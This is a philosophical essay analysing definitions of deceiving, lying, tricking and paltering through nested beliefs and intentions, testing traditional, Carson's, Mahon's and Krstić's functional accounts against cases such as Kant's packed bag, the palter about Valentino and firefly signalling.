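# Defining deception and trickery by what each party believes and intends

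## Deceiving, tricking and beliefs about other minds

To deceive someone is, roughly, to intentionally cause her to believe something false, while to trick someone is, roughly, to get a result by exploiting how she reasons. Philosophers have argued about deceiving since at least Augustine, usually alongside lying. Tricking appears mostly in newer work on manipulation, a kind of influence that philosophers commonly distinguish from both coercion and rational persuasion (changing someone's mind by offering reasons that one takes to be good). Both ideas are hard to define, in large part because they concern what one person thinks is, and wants to be, in another person's mind.

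*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives Kant's example of a householder who hopes to catch a thief and packs a bag in plain view, as though he were going on holiday. The thief wrongly concludes that the house will be empty. In *Conditions of Personhood*, Dennett describes a father whose daughter has broken some china. He leaves the pieces lying around for his wife to see, and she correctly works out what happened, as he expected. Both men counted on someone drawing a conclusion from what they left in view, but only the householder needed that conclusion to be false.

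### Deceiving, lying and tricking

On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Critics have disputed nearly every word of this definition and proposed several amendments. The traditional definition of lying is making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it is true.

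Lying requires words or a conventional sign that stands for them, such as a nod, but deceiving does not. The householder deceives the thief without saying anything to him. A deceiver can also tell the truth. In an example from *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019), Bob asks where Jim is, and Alice answers that she saw him in the cafeteria. She did, but she also saw him leave. Philosophers call this a palter, a true statement made to suggest something false. If Bob then believes that Jim is still in the cafeteria, Alice has deceived him without lying.

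The verbs "lie" and "deceive" also differ in what has to happen to the target, the person whom someone tries to deceive. Suppose Sophie falsely tells Nicole that she got no homework today, and Nicole doesn't believe her. Sophie has still lied, but she has only tried to deceive Nicole. Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, put "deceive" among what he called verbs of success, together with "win", "solve", "cure" and "persuade". Such a verb means both that someone did something and that it succeeded. It is therefore a logical contradiction to speak of deceiving someone unsuccessfully, just as it is to speak of winning a race unsuccessfully or of an unsuccessful cure. "Lie" is more like "treat", since a lie can fail to convince its target just as a treatment can fail to cure a patient.

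On the traditional definition, an attempt to deceive fails if the target does not form the intended belief, or if she forms it and it happens to be true. An attempt that fails in either way can still be a lie. Deception can also succeed by luck. Ryle notes that a cricketer may score a boundary with a careless stroke, and similarly, a clumsy deceiver whose target is gullible has still deceived her.

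Some writers use "deceive" for the attempt, whether or not it succeeds. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* defines A as deceiving B whenever A believes that a proposition is false and tries to make B believe that it is true. This definition suits people who look for signs of deceit in writing, since a text reads the same whether or not anyone believed it. But two people who agree on every fact about a case can still disagree about whether A deceived B, if one of them uses the word for the attempt and the other only for success.

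Tricking is harder to define. Dennett reports advice to forgers, from a book on fake antiques, to finish the table and then use a modern electric drill to put a hole through it in a conspicuous place. The buyer will reason that nobody disfigures a table without a reason, so the hole must have served a purpose, so the table must have been used in someone's home, so it wasn't made for sale in this shop. She draws this conclusion herself, from a premise that the forger planted. Dennett remarks that such ploys need a victim who is quite smart but not quite smart enough, which is why clever poker players have trouble with stupid ones, who miss the bluff altogether.

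The forger deceives the buyer by tricking her. The father with the china also got his result by foreseeing an inference, but his evidence was genuine and his wife's conclusion was true. If any use of another person's reasoning counts as a trick, then he tricked her, which sounds wrong to many people. Other authors use a stricter sense, in which a trick must leave the target in a faulty state of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) calls one family of such theories the Trickery Account. On this account, deception tricks a person into a faulty belief, and manipulation more broadly can also trick her into unwarranted guilt or a bad reason for acting.

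### Beliefs and intentions, one inside another

Ryle illustrates belief with a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. She will tell herself and others so, object when someone denies it, and draw conclusions from it. She will also keep to the edge, shudder, and imagine an accident. For Ryle, the belief is this whole tendency, which she has even when she isn't thinking about the ice. Not every philosopher accepts this account of belief, but it helps explain why people deceive others, since changing what someone believes changes what they are likely to do.

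A person intends a result if she acts in order to bring it about. Causing the result is not enough. Some philosophers add that nobody can intend to do something she does not expect to succeed at, a condition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites from Don Fallis. This condition causes problems when a speaker knows that her hearer distrusts her.

A nested mental state is a belief or intention about someone's belief or intention. Ordinary English becomes hard to follow after two or three layers, so symbols help. B(a, p) means "a believes that p", I(a, p) means "a intends that p", and ¬p means "it is not the case that p". Here a is Alice, b is Bob, and p is the statement that Jim is in the cafeteria.

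- B(b, p): Bob believes that Jim is in the cafeteria.
- I(a, B(b, p)): Alice intends that Bob believe that Jim is in the cafeteria.
- I(a, B(b, B(a, p))): Alice intends that Bob believe that she herself believes that Jim is in the cafeteria.

The order of an attitude is the number of mental states stacked in it, so these are first, second and third order. The core of the traditional definition of deceiving needs only the first two orders. Alice deceives Bob when p is false, B(a, ¬p), I(a, B(b, p)), B(b, p), and Alice produces Bob's belief by acting on her intention. The symbols so far do not express that last condition. The other four conditions could still hold if Bob had got the idea about the cafeteria from somebody else and never heard Alice.

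No layer guarantees another. Dennett insists that even believing p does not automatically bring a belief that one believes p. Alice might want Bob to think that she believes Jim is in the cafeteria, while expecting Bob to make up his own mind because he knows how unobservant she is. She then has the third-order intention without the second-order one. The forger has the second-order intention, since he wants the buyer to believe that the table is old, but he need not care what she supposes he believes, as she may never meet him. The packed bag involves a third-order intention, though it looks like a simpler ruse than either, because the householder wants the thief to believe something about the householder's own plans: I(a, B(b, I(a, q))), where q is "a goes away on holiday".

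If the philosopher Paul Grice is right, sincere conversation involves third-order intentions, so they are not a sign of dishonesty either. In his initial definition of what it is for a speaker to mean something by an utterance, the speaker intends the hearer to respond in a certain way, to recognise that intention, and to respond because she has recognised it. The second condition can be written as I(a, B(b, I(a, r))), where r is the hearer's responding in that way. Dennett explains that Grice added it to exclude cases like the broken china, in which the wife can learn everything her husband wants her to learn without suspecting that he was involved. The deceiver differs from the honest speaker in disbelieving the premises he supplies.

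Nested states matter for the hearer too. *Eliminating deceptions and mistaken belief to infer conversational implicature* gives an example in which David tells a dialogue program that Mark isn't there. Let p now be the statement that Mark isn't there. Normally the program's rules lead it to conclude that David believes p and that his goal is to get his hearer to believe p. But suppose the program already believes ¬p and B(David, ¬p). The second belief blocks the conclusion that David believes p, but the program still draws the conclusion about his goal. In the notation above, the hearer ends up with B(b, B(a, ¬p)) and B(b, I(a, B(b, p))), which amounts to thinking that someone is trying to deceive you.

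One fair objection is that nobody thinks in this way. A man who rang home about supper would deny that he intended his wife to recognise his intention to inform her. Elizabeth Anscombe held that such an answer is decisive, because if he was unaware of doing the thing under that description, he did not do it intentionally. Dennett replies that Grice's analysis explains too much to give up, so people must normally be unaware of these intentions. The antique buyer need not go through her argument consciously either; she may just see the hole and get a hunch. The dispute probably matters less for deceivers than for speakers in general, since a liar who is caught can often say exactly what she wanted the other person to think.

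We can also easily credit someone with more layers than he has. Dennett quotes a letter from Peter Ashley, who was sitting in the only chair his dog was allowed to sleep in. When whimpering didn't work, the dog went to the front door and scratched at it. Ashley got up to let her out, and she ran back and took the chair. The dog seems to have intended Ashley to believe that she wanted to go out, which is a third-order attitude with a desire as the innermost layer. But Dennett points out that she may simply have learnt that scratching brings Ashley to the door, in which case she needed no beliefs about his mind. This simpler explanation would have failed if she had done something new, such as growling suspiciously at the window. Dennett's rule is to ascribe the lowest order that accounts for the behaviour, and it seems a good rule for people too. A salesman who has found that a certain phrase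 sells carpets may have no view about what his customers believe when they hear it.

### Testing a definition against cases

Philosophers test such definitions by looking for counterexamples. A definition is too broad if some case meets all its conditions but isn't deception, and too narrow if some case of deception fails one of them.

The Oxford English Dictionary defines deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this definition with an example. Steffi knows of a talk about the philosopher David Lewis and the Christians. She tells Paul that there is a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", and he comes to believe that it is about C. S. Lewis. Steffi has caused a false belief by accident. If she did not deceive Paul, the dictionary's definition is too broad, and adding the word "intentionally" fixes it. A definition that required every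 deceiver to make a statement would be too narrow, because someone can also deceive by packing a bag so that others believe they are going on a trip.

A single definition can be both too broad and too narrow. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) finds both faults in a formula on which the deceiver communicates some evidence that he believes, intending the target to believe a falsehood. The formula includes failed attempts, because it doesn't require the target to end up believing the falsehood. It also excludes a man who shows his target a letter he knows to be bogus, because it requires the deceiver to make a statement and to believe his own evidence.

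An argument from a counterexample needs two premises, one about whether the case meets the definition's conditions and one about whether it is deception. A defender of the definition can deny either. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan hold that people can deceive unintentionally, so for them Steffi did deceive Paul, and her case is no objection to the dictionary definition. Thomas Carson denies that people can deceive unintentionally and uses "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without the intention. More cases like Steffi's will not change either side's view, so one has to ask what the verdict about her case was based on.

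Definitions of deception often rest on what a fluent speaker would say when told the facts. This is the natural place to begin, though people use the word loosely. They say that appearances deceive, but few would accept that a white wall in red light deceives anyone in the sense that a forger does.

Whether something counts as deception can also depend on what the concept is being used to explain. A low-nesting bird may feign a broken wing to lure a predator away from her nest. Dennett observes that biologists explain why this behaviour evolved by pointing to the usefulness of inducing false beliefs in predators, although the behaviour is rigid and the bird does not work out a scheme. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, a forum post about signalling, defines deceptive signals, for such purposes, as those we can think of as optimised to make receivers predict wrongly, as opposed to signals that happen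 to mislead on one occasion. The definition does not require a conscious mind. It is sensible for studying how signals evolve, but would be strange in a fraud trial.

Moral relevance is a third ground, and it can conflict sharply with ordinary usage. Hugo Grotius held that a lie in the strict sense violates the hearer's right to judge freely, so nobody can lie to small children, who lack that right. Alan Donagan's definition requires that the speaker make the statement freely, so a person who misdirects a murderer threatening her life does not lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the objections that one can of course lie to a murderer, whether or not one ought to, and that such definitions are lax because they stipulate that some blameworthy statements are not lies. Most philosophers keep wrongness out of the definition, which seems better, if only because it leaves room to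 ask whether a particular lie was wrong.

Definition and moral judgement still constrain each other. Suppose someone defines manipulation as every influence other than coercion and rational persuasion, and also claims that manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation points out that no influence except rational persuasion would then ever be legitimate, which few people would accept. We would have to revise the definition, the moral claim, or even our first judgement about a case, which a well-supported theory can give us reason to change.

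Most writers hold that deception differs from manipulation because it involves intentionally causing a false belief. Cohen (2020) rejects that view in *Manipulation and Deception*, and so challenges the traditional definition of deceiving. If he is right, a person can intentionally give someone a false belief without deceiving her.

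## Defining deception by false belief and intention

Philosophers usually reach the traditional definition of deceiving by adding conditions to the dictionary definition, "to cause to believe what is false". Adding "intentionally" excludes misleading appearances, such as a white object that looks red in a certain light, and accidents, such as Steffi's remark about the talk on "Lewis".

The word "intentionally" alone doesn't exclude an honest mistake. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steffi wrongly believes that there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so, and he believes her. She has intentionally caused a belief that happens to be false. Let p be "there is no talk on Friday", with Steffi as a and Paul as b. Then I(a, B(b, p)) and B(b, p) both hold, and p is false. Steffi is innocent because she believes p herself, so B(a, p) also holds. An earlier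 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry therefore adds that the deceiver must correctly believe that the belief she causes is false.

This clause completes the traditional definition of deception, which covers deceiving animals as well as people. A man can deceive his dog by pretending to throw a ball, if dogs have beliefs. But under the traditional definition of lying, he can lie only to someone he believes is a person capable of understanding him.

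### Must the deceiver think the belief false?

The clause about the deceiver's own disbelief excludes Steffi, but it may also exclude people who do deceive. Van Fraassen argued in *The Peculiar Effects of Love and Desire* (1985) that someone can deceive without knowing that what he says is false. In his example, a bridge is dangerous, but the speaker has no evidence making it unlikely that the bridge is safe, and it would suit him very well if his hearer thought it safe. If he persuades her, van Fraassen says, he has certainly deceived her. In the encyclopedia's version, the speaker, Michael, has no belief about the condition of the bridge, and the hearer is called Gertrude.

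In an example from Annette Barnes, a reclusive rabbit lives in Evelyn's garden. Alyce wants to guarantee that Evelyn believes she is seeing a rabbit there, whether or not the real one appears, so she puts a fake rabbit in the garden. Evelyn sees the fake and telephones Alyce to say that she is looking at a rabbit. Alyce can't tell from the call which rabbit Evelyn means, so she does not believe that Evelyn is wrong. Yet Alyce seems to have deceived her.

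Thomas Carson's definition accounts for both examples by requiring only that the deceiver not believe that p is true. In symbols, ¬B(a, p) replaces B(a, ¬p). Steffi still doesn't deceive Paul, since she believed what she told him, but Michael does count as a deceiver. Carson makes the same allowance for lying in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, where he says that a liar makes a statement that she believes to be false or doesn't believe to be true.

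Mahon (2007), in *A Definition of Deceiving*, keeps the stronger condition and defends it against Barnes. In the earlier version of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he replies that Michael has merely misled Gertrude about the bridge, though Michael may have deceived her about his own beliefs. He also replies that Alyce lacks the belief that she has deceived Evelyn, which a deceiver does not need.

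The reply about Alyce seems right. When she puts out the fake rabbit, she believes that anyone who takes it for a real one will be mistaken. During the telephone call she doesn't know whether this has happened yet, just as a forger may not know whether his table has sold. The definition needs a small clarification, because Alyce disbelieves what the fake would lead Evelyn to think, not the words she hears on the telephone.

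The reply about Michael is harder to accept. If he tells Gertrude that the bridge is safe, he leads her to think that he believes it. He doesn't, so he has deceived her about that. But Gertrude is going to walk across the bridge, and her complaint will be about the bridge rather than Michael's state of mind. He could also persuade her without giving any impression of what he believes. Suppose he finds an old inspection certificate, doesn't know whether it is still valid, and leaves it where she will find it. She has no false belief about what Michael thinks, because she doesn't know that he was involved. Mahon would have to say that Michael has only misled her, but many people would say that he has deceived her.

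Carson's condition also has a problem. Suppose a museum guide recites a script about a vase. She wants the visitors to believe it and has never wondered whether it is accurate. If the script is wrong, then on Carson's definition she deceives every group she takes round. Van Fraassen's own test fits her case better. For him, a deceiver differs from someone who misleads unintentionally in being culpable of persuading by "epistemically unfair means or practices". Michael vouches for something he has no grounds for, while the guide passes on in good faith what her museum gave her. The word "culpable" is awkward, since someone who deceives a murderer may deserve no blame. One could drop it and keep the requirement of unfair means, but then one must explain which means are unfair.

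### Keeping someone in a false belief

Suppose Kant's thief already believes the house is empty, then notices smoke from the chimney and begins to wonder. The householder gets a neighbour to remark loudly that the people who live there always forget to put the fire out when they go away, and the thief stops wondering. He has acquired no new belief about whether the house is empty, but the householder still seems to have deceived him about it.

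In a 1977 article, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan proposed testing such cases by asking whether the target would have lost or given up the false belief without the deceiver's act. The encyclopedia adds a weaker alternative, that the target would have been more likely to lose it. This is useful because the thief might have dismissed his doubts anyway. The neighbour's remark only needs to have made him less likely to change his mind.

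Mahon and Carson disagree about the bridge, but both accept this amendment. Mahon's definition covers a target who keeps a false belief, and Carson's, as Cohen quotes it, includes the words "or persist in believing". Mahon adds that deceiving must involve the target's own agency. The encyclopedia's version of his definition also requires the deceiver to produce the evidence on which the target bases her belief, which matters most when she reasons badly.

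### Chisholm and Feehan's eight kinds

Chisholm and Feehan thought that a person could also deceive someone by making her lose a true belief or stopping her from gaining one. They called this negative deception. In positive deception, she gains or keeps a false belief. They also thought that a person could deceive by commission, which means bringing the result about, or by omission, which means letting it happen. Each of the four results can come about in either way, so there are eight kinds of deception. Most of the examples below come from the encyclopedia.

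| Effect on the target | By commission | By omission |
|---|---|---|
| She acquires a false belief | A householder packs a bag so that a thief will think he is leaving | An employee lets a colleague read that their chief executive resigned for his health, knowing that the company forced him out for mismanaging funds |
| She keeps a false belief | A neighbour explains away the smoke that made the thief doubt | A parent does not correct a child's belief in Santa Claus |
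| She loses a true belief | Someone distracts a person who irretrievably forgets things when distracted | Someone does not prevent a distraction that will have the same effect |
| She does not gain a true belief | Someone hides part of a newspaper so that a reader will not learn of a distant earthquake | Someone who knows about the earthquake says nothing |

Sakama and Caminada (2010), in *The Many Faces of Deception*, later put these kinds into a logic of action and belief.

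The usual objection to the lower half of the table is that ignorance is not error. If q is the true statement "Tallinn is the capital of Estonia", someone who does not know what the capital is is in the state ¬B(b, q), while someone who believes it is Riga is in the state B(b, ¬q). Mahon holds that causing ignorance is keeping someone in the dark, and that deceiving someone requires leaving them with a false belief. Chisholm and Feehan themselves admit that Augustine and Aquinas did not call hiding the truth deception.

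The encyclopedia supports this objection with the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, in which clients pay a company called Lacuna to erase their memories of past relationships. Lacuna makes its clients ignorant, but it does not seem to deceive them. The earthquake is a better example, because the clients' consent may be what makes us reluctant to call Lacuna's treatment deception. The reader who never sees the hidden page has no false belief about the earthquake, and if she later finds out, she will probably say that someone kept the news from her.

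Many cases of hiding involve a false belief, though not about the thing hidden. If the reader believes she has the whole newspaper, and the person who removed the page meant her to believe this, he has deceived her about the newspaper. This may be why negative deception can sound like deception when one describes a case in detail. Mahon's narrower definition already covers such cases without implying that every kept secret deceives everyone who doesn't know it.

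Omissions raise a different problem for Chisholm and Feehan's full definition, which doesn't require intention. By that definition, a person deceives whenever she causes or allows any of the four changes. Suppose a bus passenger knows the capital of Estonia but doesn't tell the other passengers because the subject never crosses her mind. She is then deceiving those who remain ignorant of it. The definition would exclude her if it covered only people who intentionally allow someone to remain in ignorance or error.

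Even when someone stays silent intending to mislead, the silence seems more like deception if the target expects to be told when something is wrong. In *People v. Meza*, a 1987 California case, prospective juror Eric Luis Meza kept silent and did not raise his hand in response to questions. The court took this as a negative answer and found him guilty of perjury. In *Lying and omissions*, Fallis holds that silence can amount to lying when people can take it as a communication, and that half-truths and other deceptive omissions can be as misleading and dangerous as outright lies. The parent who lets a child go on believing in Santa Claus is somewhere between Meza and the passenger on the bus, and it isn't clear that a definition should settle her case.

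### Deceiving without saying anything false

Kant's householder relies on a natural sign. People pack bags before a holiday, so a packed bag is evidence of one, just as smoke is evidence of fire. Other deceivers rely on conventional signs that make no statement, such as a wedding ring on someone who isn't married or a police uniform on someone who isn't an officer. Someone can also deceive by asking a question or by saying something true in a fake accent.

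The target of deception need not be the person addressed. Suppose Mickey and Danny both believe the FBI is listening to their telephone call, and Mickey tells Danny that the pick-up is at midnight tomorrow. If this is false and the agents believe it, Mickey has deceived them. He has not lied to them on the traditional definition of lying, because he wasn't speaking to them.

The best-known example of deceiving with a true statement comes from the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay. Mary is going out with John, and Valentino is her former boyfriend. John asks whether she has seen Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with Valentino the night before. John asked a yes-or-no question, so he will naturally take her reply as an answer to it. He will conclude that she hasn't seen Valentino, since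 a man that ill would hardly be going out.

Mary believes what she says but disbelieves the conclusion she intends John to draw from it. If he draws it, the traditional definition counts her as a deceiver, because it requires her to disbelieve what she causes him to believe, which need not be what she says. If p is "Mary has not seen Valentino this week", then B(a, ¬p), I(a, B(b, p)) and B(b, p) all hold, as they would if she had said "no".

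Bill Clinton's statement "There is no improper relationship" worked in a similar way, if he meant people to believe that there had never been one. The verb "is" limited his claim to the present. An academic who books a restaurant table as "Dr." palters if she hopes the staff will take her for a physician, who is likely to be richer. A thief can even deceive by confessing. When asked whether he stole the money, he replies in an ironic tone, "Yeah, right, of course I did." His words are true, but his tone leads the other person to believe that he didn't steal it.

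Some writers count palters as lies. Sissela Bok defines a lie as any intentionally deceptive message that someone states, which would make Mary a liar. Jörg Meibauer would also call her a liar, because he counts what a speaker implies as well as what she says. Both can accept that Mary deceives John if he believes her. Frederick Schauer and Richard Zeckhauser call a true statement a palter only if it succeeds in deceiving. The encyclopedia rejects that condition, so on its usage Mary palters even if John isn't deceived.

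### Deceiving without intending to

Cohen reports that the vast majority of thinkers regard intention as necessary for deceiving, but Alfred Mele disagrees. When people say "unless I am deceived, I left my keys in my car", "deceived" means only "mistaken", and the dictionary gives the active verb a corresponding sense. Mele concludes that he unintentionally deceived his son in this sense when he told him, wrongly, that the son's keys were on Mele's desk.

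Krstić, in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2023), replies that the argument works only if "deceive" and "cause to believe what is false" mean the same, and denies that they do. But he thinks Mele is partly right. According to Krstić, Mele's example sounds wrong because Mele gave his son a false belief by mistake, and any good definition must exclude mistakes and accidents. Requiring an intention would exclude them, but Krstić proposes requiring a function instead. On his view, behaviour is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead, which means to cause a false belief or make someone's degree of confidence in a proposition less accurate.

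His first reason comes from animals. A western hog-nosed snake deters predators by playing dead. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* answer the flashes of *Photinus* males with the signal of a *Photinus* female, and eat the males that come down to mate. Krstić writes that the flash means food to the *Photuris* female, and probably no firefly intends to affect what another firefly believes. Biologists and philosophers still describe such behaviour as deception.

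He takes his account of functions from Justin Garson. The function of a trait or behaviour is whatever it did in the past that helped it spread or persist within a population. Where it had a chain of effects, its function is the first activity in the chain. So the function of the heart is to beat, and the circulation of the blood is a beneficial result. Similarly, the function of the snake's behaviour is to mislead, and getting rid of predators is a beneficial result. Deception occurs when behaviour with the function of misleading does mislead someone, at least partly because it has that function.

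The benefit explains why the behaviour exists, but a particular act can be deceptive without producing it. If the snake fools a harmless passer-by, it has deceived him even though it gains nothing. Krstić makes the same point with a swindler who writes that a distant uncle in Nigeria has left you a fortune. If you believe the story, he has deceived you, even if you have no money to send. If you see through it but send money out of pity, he benefits but hasn't deceived you.

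Krstić's second reason is that people often behave like the firefly. He calls them deceptive if the function of what they do is to mislead, and deceitful if they also intend to mislead. One of his examples is Penniless, a job candidate who has spent years looking for an academic post and has lost faith in his research. He follows the common advice not to be himself, and presents himself to the interviewers as a calm, well-organised professional. Penniless may be thinking only about getting the job, but candidates like him put on such performances because misleading a committee gets them hired more often than telling it the truth would.

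The purest example is the women in Renaissance Venice who, according to Krstić, were deceptive without being deceitful. They enlarged their pupils with an extract of the plant belladonna because people then thought large pupils beautiful. Recent research has found that people's pupils grow largest when they look at someone who arouses them, and that men are most attracted to women with large pupils. One explanation is that large pupils suggest sexual interest. If so, belladonna made the women more attractive by giving a false impression of arousal. The women couldn't have known this, and thought large pupils were attractive in themselves.

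Krstić explains the difference between these women and Mele with an example from Donald Davidson. A man flips a switch to turn on the light, which illuminates the room and also alerts a prowler he doesn't know about. He alerts the prowler by accident, but illuminating the room is no accident, even if he never thought of his action in those terms, because that is what turning on a light is for. Krstić compares Mele's giving his son a false belief to alerting the prowler, and the deceptive effect of make-up to illuminating the room. His example of the make-up case is a middle-aged television host who puts it on to look younger and thinks of it as a demand of his profession.

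Self-deception gives Krstić a further motive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception*, if deceiving oneself were like intentionally deceiving someone else, the self-deceiver would have to believe both p and ¬p, and carry out a plan to believe something she knows is false. Many philosophers reply that self-deceivers deceive themselves unintentionally. Krstić objects that this makes self-deception a mere error, unless something other than intention distinguishes the two. A function could distinguish them. The television host might come to be deceived by his own make-up without planning to be, and this would still not be an accident.

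### The signalling version

Some philosophers of biology also define deception by how signals work instead of by intention. On what Krstić calls the standard view, associated with Brian Skyrms, a signal is deceptive if it changes the probabilities in the wrong direction, misleads the receiver, and systematically benefits the sender. The benefit replaces the intention required by the traditional definition. For example, low-ranked male monkeys sometimes give a leopard alarm when a new male tries to join their group. The others flee up the trees, and the newcomer doesn't get in. Such calls persist because they benefit the caller, so the other monkeys' false expectation is not an accident. A monkey that gives the alarm because it mistook a bush for a leopard is not deceiving the others.

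Jonathan Birch does not make the sender's benefit a separate condition for deception. He requires that the sender's strategy exploit a disposition that serves the receiver well in other circumstances. An example is the disposition to run up a tree at a leopard alarm, which protects the receiver when there is a leopard.

*Maybe Lying Can't Exist* gives a numerical version of the firefly case. A firefly of an imaginary prey species approaches a new area, which contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6, and nothing with probability 1/2. At first only mates flash, so when the prey sees a flash, it becomes certain that there is a mate. Then a predator starts to imitate the flash. When the prey sees the imitation, its probability for a predator falls from 1/6 to 0, even though a predator is there. The signal is deceptive because it makes the prey's beliefs less accurate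 and gets the predator a meal.

But suppose that the prey species adapts, so that after a flash its members assign a probability of 2/3 to a mate and 1/3 to a predator. When a predator flashes, the prey's probability for a predator rises from 1/6 to 1/3. The prey's belief has become more accurate, so on this definition the flash no longer deceives it, even if it still flies down and the predator eats it. Don Fallis and Peter Lewis accept this result and hold that not all sneaky behaviour is deception.

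A comment on the same post gives what looks like a decisive counterexample to measuring accuracy only by the true state. Someone is searching for an object that is equally likely to be north, east, south or west. Two thirds of the witnesses she might meet will tell her the truth, and one third will send her in the opposite direction. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". Her probability for the north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, so she becomes more accurate about the true state. But her probability for the south rises from 1/4 to 2/3, and she walks directly away from the object, so the witness has surely deceived her.

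Krstić's wording avoids this, because he asks about confidence in *a* proposition. The searcher's confidence in the false proposition that the object is in the south has gone up. So has the adapted firefly's confidence that there is a mate, from 1/3 to 2/3. Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett avoid the problem differently, by taking a signal's meaning from the part of the game in which sender and receiver both want to communicate. The flash then means "mate" however often predators use it, so a predator's flash is false.

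### Whether people are like fireflies

An intention theorist can accept nearly everything that Krstić says about snakes and fireflies, including that their behaviour is deceptive and that its function explains why it persists. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) likewise offers a functional definition for learning agents in games. But none of this shows that a human being can deceive another without intending to. The intention theorist can use Krstić's own distinction to call the behaviour deceptive while holding that a person deceives only when she is deceitful. She can then use Carson's term "mislead" for the unintentional cases.

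The argument therefore depends on the human examples, and the belladonna case is weaker than it looks. An admirer who finds large pupils beautiful may never form any belief about whether the woman is aroused. If he doesn't, she hasn't deceived him on the traditional definition, whatever she intended. If he does, it seems much more natural to say that her eyes gave him the wrong idea than that *she* deceived him. Krstić answers that people feel tricked when they discover hidden make-up or a false manner on a first date, and his theory explains the feeling. But the feeling would probably fade if they learned that the other person had no idea what impression she was giving.

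Krstić considers the objection that he argues in a circle, using the examples to support his theory and the theory to classify the examples. He replies that rival accounts of biological deception classify them in the same way. Penniless's performance misinforms the committee and benefits candidates like him, as Skyrms's view requires. It also exploits a habit of hiring impressive candidates that usually serves committees well, as Birch's requires. Krstić also cites close parallels among animals, such as monarch butterflies that lack the usual toxins but look just like those that have them. But philosophers designed those accounts for creatures without intentions, so it is hardly surprising that the accounts don't require intention for deception. Their agreement doesn't show that deception among people is the same as biological deception.

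An intention theorist could also argue that Krstić has overlooked an intention. Lawyers say that a man who bombs a bus to kill his wife obliquely intends the deaths of the other passengers, because he knows they will die and accepts it. Penniless may likewise know that he will mislead the committee. Krstić accepts that this covers some candidates, but points out that others don't realise what they are doing, and nobody can obliquely intend a consequence that she doesn't foresee. There is another reason to be wary of this defence. A woman who dyes her hair because she likes the colour may know that strangers will think it is natural. If foreseeing a false belief were enough, she would be intentionally deceiving them. It seems better to require that the deceiver aim at the false belief, either for its own sake or as a means, and to accept that Penniless deceives the committee only if he aims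 to mislead it.

The functional account also has trouble with ordinary deception. On Garson's theory, behaviour gets its function from what it did in the past. Kant's householder may be the first person to pack a bag to catch a thief. If so, packing a bag has no history of misleading thieves, yet he clearly deceives this one. Krstić could say that the ruse belongs to some older and wider kind of behaviour, such as planting false clues, but one can find a wide enough kind for almost anything. Or he could say that the householder's purpose gives the act its function, but then the act is deception because the householder intended the thief to believe something false.

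## Intentions about what the target believes of the speaker

The traditional definition of lying requires only one intention, that the hearer believe what the speaker says. Speaker a lies to hearer b when a states p to b, believes that p is false, B(a, ¬p), and intends b to believe p, I(a, B(b, p)). Most liars also want the hearer to think they are sincere, but the definition leaves this out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why this matters with the example of Maximilian, a crime boss who secretly believes that his henchman Alessandro is a police informant. Maximilian tells him, "There are no informants in my organization." He can hardly expect Alessandro to believe this, since an informant would know it is false. He wants Alessandro to believe that Maximilian believes it, presumably so that Alessandro will feel safe. If p is Maximilian's statement, I(a, B(b, B(a, p))) holds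 but I(a, B(b, p)) does not. On the traditional definition, Maximilian has tried to deceive Alessandro but has not lied to him.

A speaker can also intend the target to believe something without intending the target to think that the speaker believes it. Sarah wants Andrew to buy shares in Cadbury, so she wants him to believe, falsely, that Kraft is about to bid for the company. Andrew distrusts her, so she gets Charlie, whom Andrew trusts, to tell him that the bid is coming and that Sarah believes it isn't. Then she tells Andrew that Kraft is about to bid. She intends him to conclude that there is a bid and that she is mistaken in believing otherwise.

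Several definitions treat these two speakers differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry constructs one from remarks by Bernard Williams, on which a liar must intend to deceive her hearer about what she believes. Williams's own definition, quoted in an earlier version of the entry, is closer to the traditional one because it requires an intention to deceive the hearer about the content of the assertion. Mahon accepts either intention, while Harry Frankfurt requires both. If Harry tells Michael that he has no change in his pocket, but doesn't intend Michael to think that he believes it, then by Frankfurt's definition he isn't lying, even if he wants Michael to believe that there is no change there.

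| Definition | Intention required | Does Maximilian lie? | Does Sarah lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | I(a, B(b, p)) | No | Yes |
| Built from Williams's remarks | I(a, B(b, B(a, p))) | Yes | No |
| Mahon | At least one of the two | Yes | Yes |
| Frankfurt | Both | No | No |

Maximilian seems to be a liar, which counts against the traditional definition and Frankfurt's. Sarah is harder to judge, because she says something she believes to be false to get Andrew to believe it, but her plan requires him to think she is insincere. Anyone who calls her a liar has reason to prefer Mahon's definition, though that definition doesn't explain why two such different intentions should produce the same kind of act.

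One explanation is that both speakers use an untruthful statement to cause some false belief, which is all that Glen Newey's definition of lying requires. But by that definition, a man who jokes in a fake French accent, "I am the King of France," is lying even if the only false belief he intends to cause is that he is French.

### Assertion, trust and open sincerity

Chisholm and Feehan thought that a liar must assert something, and that asserting is more than stating. People state things without asserting them when they joke, act in a play or cross their fingers. On Chisholm and Feehan's definition, a asserts p to b if a states p to b in circumstances that, a believes, justify b in believing two things. One is that a believes p. The other is that a intends to help cause b to believe that a believes p. If J(b, q) means "b is justified in believing q", the conditions are:

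- B(a, J(b, B(a, p)))
- B(a, J(b, I(a, B(b, B(a, p)))))

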